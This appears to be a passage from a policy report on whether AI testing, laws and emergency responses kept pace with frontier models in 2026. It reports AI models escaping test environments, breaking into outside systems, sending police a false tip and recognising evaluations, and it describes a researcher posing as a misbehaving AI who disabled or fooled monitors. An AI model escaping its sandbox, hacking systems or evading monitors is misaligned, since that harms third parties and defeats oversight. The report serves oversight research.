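Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 may have met the norm. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release, but it is unclear whether its access lasted that long, and it delivered preliminary results on 1 August. The window for Mythos 5.1 was half the norm, and the UK institute's window for Opus 4.6 was 15% of it. But neither document sets an absolute minimum, and Anthropic could argue that Opus 4.6 was not substantially novel, since it came out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5.

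The figures have too many gaps to show a trend. Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, which may have been longer or shorter than those in the table. Testers often work on a checkpoint, a version saved before training ends, which can behave differently from the model the public gets. A tester who receives a model a week before launch may also have to report several days before it, which leaves less than a week for testing. Testers trying to provoke bad behaviour from GPT-4o seem to have had about two and a half months before its release in 2024, but Chen inferred this from the dates of the whole exercise, and the testers saw several unfinished versions.

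Outside testers have sometimes had no days with a model before its release. The UK institute got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A week earlier, it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get new models from either company.

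The US government had asked developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed that the request explains the missing test of Mythos 5.1. But the request shows that a plan relying on the British institute also needs the US government's consent in practice, even though no law requires it.

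### What testers do with the time

For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to its research. METR also used its ten days to run a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it.

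Money can shorten some of this work, because computers can run many tasks at once, but building a new test is harder to rush. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. An upper limit matters because it would show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as automate AI research. To find one by testing alone, METR would have had to develop more hard tasks.

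Testers can build tasks before a model arrives, but they have to guess how hard to make them, and guessing correctly is getting more difficult. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Experiments on people, such as Anthropic's long biology trial, take even longer than testing a model on tasks.

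Testers can't design some experiments until they have seen how the model behaves. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had this problem with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one version on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another two days later, which left at most eight business days before the launch. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's own audit found that the model could sometimes recognise standard tests, so these were probably not enough.

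Apollo was right to refuse to vouch for the model, because readers might have taken a rushed assessment as evidence that it was safe. But Apollo had no power to delay the release, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February without the outside audit.

Short tests can still turn up problems. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it.

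### What slower reviews found

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risks on a schedule that doesn't depend on a launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July. These included an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if it was wrong.

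On 20 October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

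The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement, because an argument that a model is too weak to do much harm has to be replaced for each more capable model. METR's reassurance depends on capabilities being limited, but they are improving rapidly, and faster than the methods for measuring them.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's confidential internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. So reading the report closely, without running new tests, was enough to show that Anthropic's case did not fully support its conclusion.

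In September, METR's ten-day test of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR's next review was longer and had more access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data, also found that the risk from the July models had been low, but METR now thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two exercises examined different models, so the extra time and access may not explain the new warning.

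The warning came on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

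Working inside a company can reveal things that testing a model from outside can't. METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find the same attack very hard. METR now considers regular assessments of whole companies much more promising than tests of single models at release.

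A slower review can also help by making the company look again at its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but left some out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the missing transcripts in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, before that model's release, and nobody noticed it for seven months.

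Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. The incident is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 meant harm, but much better evidence that a model can do harm before release, even during a safety test.

### Whether release is the right checkpoint

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to attach any requirements to releases. They argue that companies are usually in a hurry to launch, so if a release depends on a test, managers will push staff to finish it on time even if the quality suffers badly. Rushing also takes safety researchers away from work that may matter more. The three-day window for Opus 4.6 fits this prediction.

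Release may also be the wrong deadline for outside testing. The developer's staff have often used a model for weeks before the public gets it, and by then it could have sabotaged their research or been stolen. A rule tied to release gives the impression that a model is harmless until then, and it may never apply to a model the company keeps for itself. It could even encourage secrecy, because a developer that finds the tests a burden can delay releasing its best model and use it internally to build the next one.

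Requiring the tests before internal use instead could fix this, but it would make the rush worse, and companies would resist revealing models they haven't announced. It is also hard to define when internal use begins, because developers keep training models while using them.

The proposed alternative is to report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. The company would also have to report on any internal model that was clearly more capable than its public ones and had been in use for longer than a set period. Anthropic's risk reports already follow this kind of schedule.

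Regular reports will sometimes arrive after a new model is in use, so the company needs a safety buffer, meaning safeguards good enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six. Evidence about today's model can then support using the next one, if progress is gradual.

The size of the buffer needed depends on how old the evidence gets. Suppose a company reports every three months and outside reviewers need another three, slightly less than METR took in 2026. Just before a new review comes out, the newest reviewed evidence is six months old, so a six-month buffer is barely enough. If the company reports only every six months, as Anthropic's policy allows, the evidence can be nine months old.

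If development doubles in speed, safeguards designed to last six months at the old pace will last only three. A company could compensate by reporting monthly and finishing reviews within two months. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was already developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

A sudden jump in ability would be worse, because more frequent reports might not catch it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk assessment. The buffer also requires somebody to predict how dangerous the next models will be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. If Cotra is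 right, nobody can tell whether a buffer meant to last six months will last that long.

There is still a good case for keeping release as a checkpoint. Companies already test models and publish system cards at that point, and building a new process may be too difficult. Outsiders can see a launch but may never learn when internal use started. A company that wants to sell a model also has a strong reason to finish whatever the launch requires, but may lose little by submitting a quarterly report late. For some dangers, release is also the critical moment. A novice who wants help with a biological weapon, for example, usually can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use.

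Misuse safeguards should be tested before release, and testers should get closer to 20 business days than three. For misalignment, regular reviews of the whole company make more sense, along with a check before staff start relying on a new model.

More time won't help much if the company restricts what reviewers can see. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but said it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. Apollo's part was a four-month pilot to test whether OpenAI's models might act against users and whether its safeguards would detect it. By early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that it might not reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited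 Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

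## Laws meant to arrive before the risk: the EU AI Act and US legislation

Outside testers depend on the companies they test to give them access and time. A law could guarantee both, and the European Union began writing one in 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. The EU AI Act is a good test of whether institutions deliver on time because almost every part of it has a date.

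### The EU AI Act by date

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and label others high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. Makers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep records and let a person oversee the system. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do all of these tasks and many others.

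ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the AI Act. In June 2023 Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of the models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, but the final deal of December 2023 included binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

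The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its parts due to apply in stages.

| Part | First due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | On time |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | 30 April 2025 | At least 17 months late |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Ten weeks late |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | On time |
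| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The Code of Practice, which contains the norm of 20 business days for outside testing, explains how developers can meet their duties. It was late but came out three weeks before those duties applied, and the Commission did not change their start date. The standards were so late that the EU postponed the duties they supported.

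The parts that took effect on time matter more for a plan concerned with frontier models. The postponed duties mostly cover areas such as hiring, education and credit, where a delay does real harm but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### What the "digital omnibus" changed

The EU moved the high-risk dates with an amending law, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, failed to agree on it in April 2026 but reached agreement in May. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's on 29 June. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*,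 the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

EU institutions adopted the postponement on time, only eight months after the Commission proposed it. They can evidently legislate fast when missing a date would cause immediate trouble for thousands of companies.

The Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the other main changes. Member states have until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Machinery will fall under its own safety law rather than directly under the Act. From December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that make child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent.

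Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this. An independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore not quite right when it says that nothing already in force was rolled back.

### How late standards delayed the law

The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems are general. A system must be suitably accurate, for example, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has approved, regulators presume it complies with the law. A company can comply without one, but it has to work out its own method, which regulators might not accept.

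The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. Their first deadline was April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, the chair of the drafting group already expected to finish about eight months late (Brandstätter, 2024, *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*). By April 2025, the bodies were promising the standards for some time in 2026 (Euronews, 2025).

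The Commission then set a new deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. That left no time for the Commission to review the standards or for companies to put them into practice. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted emergency measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Even with these measures, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the standards, after the duties were due to start.

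Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium concerned with AI quality, says the delay did not surprise many people involved. He cites the scale of the work and disputes among the hundreds of experts about working methods and who could take part. Some wanted to move quickly enough to meet the August 2026 date, while others worried about technical quality and consensus. Both aims are reasonable, but a process that depends on hundreds of people agreeing is poorly suited to a fixed deadline.

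National governments were late too. According to the final text of the omnibus, companies faced a heavy burden partly because national authorities and the system for checking products were slow to be set up. By the summer of 2025, companies and some governments were asking for more time. More than 40 large European companies called for a two-year pause that July, and Sweden's prime minister had also suggested a pause. The Commission firmly refused, then proposed the omnibus four and a half months later.

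The Act did not require the duties to wait for the standards. The Commission could have kept the date and issued temporary guidance, an option its spokesman had mentioned in April 2025. But every party had a good reason to want more time. Companies lacked clear instructions, some governments lacked regulators, and the Commission risked enforcing a law that few companies knew how to follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement partly to a wish to have the standards ready before the requirements apply.

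The EU AI Act was a binding law with a fixed date, but its high-risk duties also depended on at least three further pieces of work, from the standards bodies, the national governments and the Commission's reviewers. A forecaster needed to account for these too, because a delay in any of them could become an argument for delaying the law.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the current dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, everybody will have the same reasons to ask for more time in 2027.

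### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

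In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the escape at OpenAI, in which an agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the break-ins by an Anthropic model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews, says the Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

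The Act may not cover these incidents. Its duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, whereas the OpenAI escape involved an unreleased model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this doubt, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the sceptics are right, the Act, like testing tied to a release, misses risks from unreleased models.

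In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman nevertheless said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. "Fully" was an exaggeration, because the high-risk duties had been postponed to 2027. But the Office did start using its powers promptly, and it was on time by the Act's own calendar. OpenAI's agents, however, had escaped in July, a few weeks before the Office could enforce anything.

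### California and New York

State legislators in the US have moved much faster. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut them down, and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* describes other provisions, such as requiring data centres to check the identity of customers who want large amounts of computing power.

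The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so this report counts it as not delivered. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry group CCIA, reports that he objected to the bill as too broad and not properly based on risk.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Newsom signed it and less than six months after Wiener added its main transparency duties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the new state bills had dropped some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including liability for developers.

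New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She proposed changes that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls a complete rewrite, and legislators won back part of what she had cut.

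Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger protections. She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law now resembles California's, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists additions on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight. The law also creates a state office that can write further rules, so some of its requirements aren't settled yet.

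Illinois has since passed a similar law. California's and New York's laws are both weaker than the bills that came before them. They help plans that need companies to disclose more, but do very little for plans that need somebody to stop a dangerous release.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus that month, with President Trump still opposed to regulation.

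Some members of Congress had hoped a federal law would replace the state ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they backed the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

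By December the proposals were much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan |
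| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Meet government safety standards before internal or public use | Get approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement would let the government ban fully automated AI research. These powers come closer than anything in the other two bills to the enforceable pause that many safety plans need.

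Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Department can sometimes act without such a law, and has already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If Congress had passed the act on 19 November 2026, the day its sponsors published the outline, most of it would have taken effect in May 2028. The new regulator would probably also have to write rules in those 18 months, and US agencies meet only about half of such deadlines.

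The bills also come at the end of a Congress, so any that haven't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect the Democrats, who are taking control, to hold many more hearings, but a bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Years of lawmaking and model generations

Companies number their models as they like, so any count of generations is rough. The one below includes only releases with a new whole number from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out in March 2023, Claude 2 that July, Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 4 in May 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025, Claude 5 in June 2026 and GPT-6 late that summer.

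| Law | Proposed | Binding | Years | Generations released in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 | 5 |
| EU power to enforce them | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 | 7 |
| EU stand-alone high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.6 | 8 so far |
| EU high-risk duties for products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7.3 | 8 so far |
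| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Never | – | 5 so far |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 | 2 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 | 4 so far |

These figures depend heavily on the starting point. Parliament voted to add general-purpose models in June 2023, and the duties on those models took just over two years to apply, a span of three model generations. SB 53 looks slower when counted from SB 1047, because by that count California took almost two years to get any binding law.

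The count also leaves out large improvements between whole-numbered versions. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.5 and 5.6, among others, before GPT-6. A better measure may be the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which METR reported in March 2025 had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, task length would grow about sixfold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply.

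A law that takes effect after several generations of models is still useful because it can cover every later one. The harm from the delay depends on what the earlier models do in the meantime and whether anyone can undo it.

### The case for slow laws and weak ones

Delay improved the AI Act at least once. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, the law would have had no duties for the models behind ChatGPT, and those duties now seem to be its most important part for safety. But the EU can amend a law in eight months, as it did with the omnibus, so an early Act with a quick amendment after ChatGPT might have produced the same duties a year or more sooner. That may be too optimistic, because legislators usually agree more easily to relax duties than to add them, although the omnibus did add a ban.

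There is also a reasonable case for postponing the high-risk rules. Without standards or enough working regulators, applying them in August 2026 might have produced a lot of paperwork and little protection. A 16-month delay may be worth accepting for software that screens job applicants if it gives companies rules they can follow, but this argument is much weaker for a danger that could be irreversible.

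A rule written too early may also require the wrong thing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 1047, for example, generally applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom complained that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model built on an earlier one whose final training run, it had reported, cost under $6 million.

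Anthropic struggled to predict what to test for even in its own models, and legislators probably can't do better.

*Trust but Verify* therefore favours laws like SB 53, which let companies design their own safeguards but make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies a way to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that legislators should start with mandatory transparency when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Such laws have spread quickly, and the incident reports they produce may help legislators write better ones. Critics think even these requirements are excessive. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that the disclosures could be expensive to prepare and could expose trade secrets or weaknesses.

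The larger problem for a safety plan is that SB 53 makes a company follow a framework it wrote itself. Anthropic's more loosely worded commitment on pausing would be very hard to violate. A firm promise would carry more legal risk, so the law may slightly discourage companies from making one. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain the change.

Some people who want strong laws also worry that quick wins could hurt them politically. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written after the 2025 Paris summit, advised the safety movement to save its political capital and perhaps even distance itself from broad state bills. Leicht argued that opponents would blame the movement for every flaw in those laws, which were unlikely to affect what the leading developers did anyway.

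A backlash came in December 2025, when Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfered with a light national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But a year later three states had such laws, and all three serious federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. So far, the quick wins don't seem to have done the lasting damage Leicht feared.

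The incidents of 2026 probably did more than the state laws to change minds in Congress. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Representative Sara Jacobs argues for the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

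## Emergency responses to AI events in 2026

New laws take years, but officials and companies can also act with powers they already have. They did so several times in 2026, and enough of the dates are public to test the common claim that institutions can't respond quickly to AI.

A response has three stages. Someone has to notice the problem (detection), someone with authority has to choose what to do (decision), and that choice has to change something (effect). The table lists the two sets of cryptography findings separately because the responses to them differed so much.

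| Event | Detection | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Not disclosed | Export order on 12 June (day 3) | Anthropic withdraws both models that night |
| Claude sends police a false tip, 18 July | 28 September (day 72) | Anthropic stops the test on 28 September | Police learn of the tip on 7 October (day 81) |
| Anthropic publishes results on newer cryptography, 30 November | Before publication | Experts report by 30 November, US standards agency on 3 December | None needed |
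| AI models find weaknesses in cryptography now in use, date not disclosed | During testing by the two developers | Public US warning on 2 December | The two developers plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027 |

In the cases with known dates, people with the power to act made a decision within a few hours to a few days of learning about a problem, so the claim that institutions rarely deliver on time is wrong about decisions. The long delays came earlier, before anyone had noticed the problem, or later, while many organisations replaced their systems. These events are too few to give a base rate, and the detection times probably understate the typical delay because the table can't include incidents that nobody has found yet.

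### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence without first writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could have the models. The law firm described applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

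The restriction covered only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone late that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It probably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign.

The stated reason for the US export limits on Anthropic's AI models was national security. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) describes the concern that criminals or hostile states could misuse the models by jailbreaking them, which means getting them to ignore their safeguards. The legal basis is harder to assess because the government had not made the order public when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. That article noted that Anthropic said only that the order cited "national security authorities".

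President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days earlier, but it called for a voluntary framework. Just Security pointed out that the order cited no statute that would allow compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department used its existing power over exports instead.

The authority already existed, but the action looks improvised. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the move and that no such review was required. That helps explain why Commerce could act in three days, when US agencies finish significant rules more than a year late on average. Consultation is slow, but it can also show an agency that an order aimed at foreigners will cut off Americans too.

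Commerce later let some trusted partners use the models, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement altogether. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

It is unclear how much safer people were afterwards. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards, which would be a lasting benefit. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. During the 18 days, the models were unavailable to most people who might have misused them and to most who wanted to use them to fix flaws in their own software.

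Three days is also the most favorable measure of the response time. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model in April, so officials had about two months to arrange a test before a model of the same class went on general sale. A review in May could have found the weakness without anyone having to withdraw a product.

Critics also doubted the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* aired a suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over limits on military use of Claude. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire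 to Licensing* (2026).

### Licensing in practice

The executive order let developers voluntarily give the government access to a top model up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October 2026, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the result was a licensing system in practice, because the government had forced one leading developer to withdraw its models and got another to limit a release. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight can't safely refuse the next request.

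The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June. Just Security expected courts to stop any permit system without a basis in statute, and this may be right about the law. But Anthropic complied within hours and the order lasted less than three weeks, which left little time for a lawsuit.

Developers also don't know the rules. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's general approach a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

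The events of June set a mixed precedent for safety plans. They showed that the US government can get a frontier model off the market in one evening, which many people would have doubted in May. But planners need to know what would trigger that power, and the threshold, if there is one, is secret. Export controls also leave a gap in protection against misalignment, because a developer could keep training a model and using it internally with American staff. The bills pending in Congress would at least give the government an explicit power to block dangerous models.

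### The cryptography findings

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. Experts have long expected large quantum computers to break much of the cryptography in use, so the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first "post-quantum" standards in August 2024. When AI models began making discoveries about cryptography in 2026, these replacements were already available.

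On 30 November Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattices, the area of mathematics behind the main new standards for post-quantum cryptography. Three supported the security of some lattice systems, but the fourth reported progress in attacking others, so people needed to know quickly whether the new standards were safe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the result did not break the standards. The panel expected further improvements on the result and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the findings and remained confident in its standards.

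The panel's assessment dates from November, so it must have been ready by the day the papers came out. Anthropic had presumably shown the experts the work beforehand. This was much easier than most emergencies because nobody had to change any systems, but the public got a competent assessment almost as soon as it had reason to want one.

The other discoveries concern cryptography that people use today. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

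The government went public about the encryption flaws on 2 December, but its message was confusing. In a joint notice, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's own notice that day called the flaws "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a flaw can threaten secrets that must be kept for decades without putting bank accounts at risk this month. But officials had time to prepare the notices and could have explained this.

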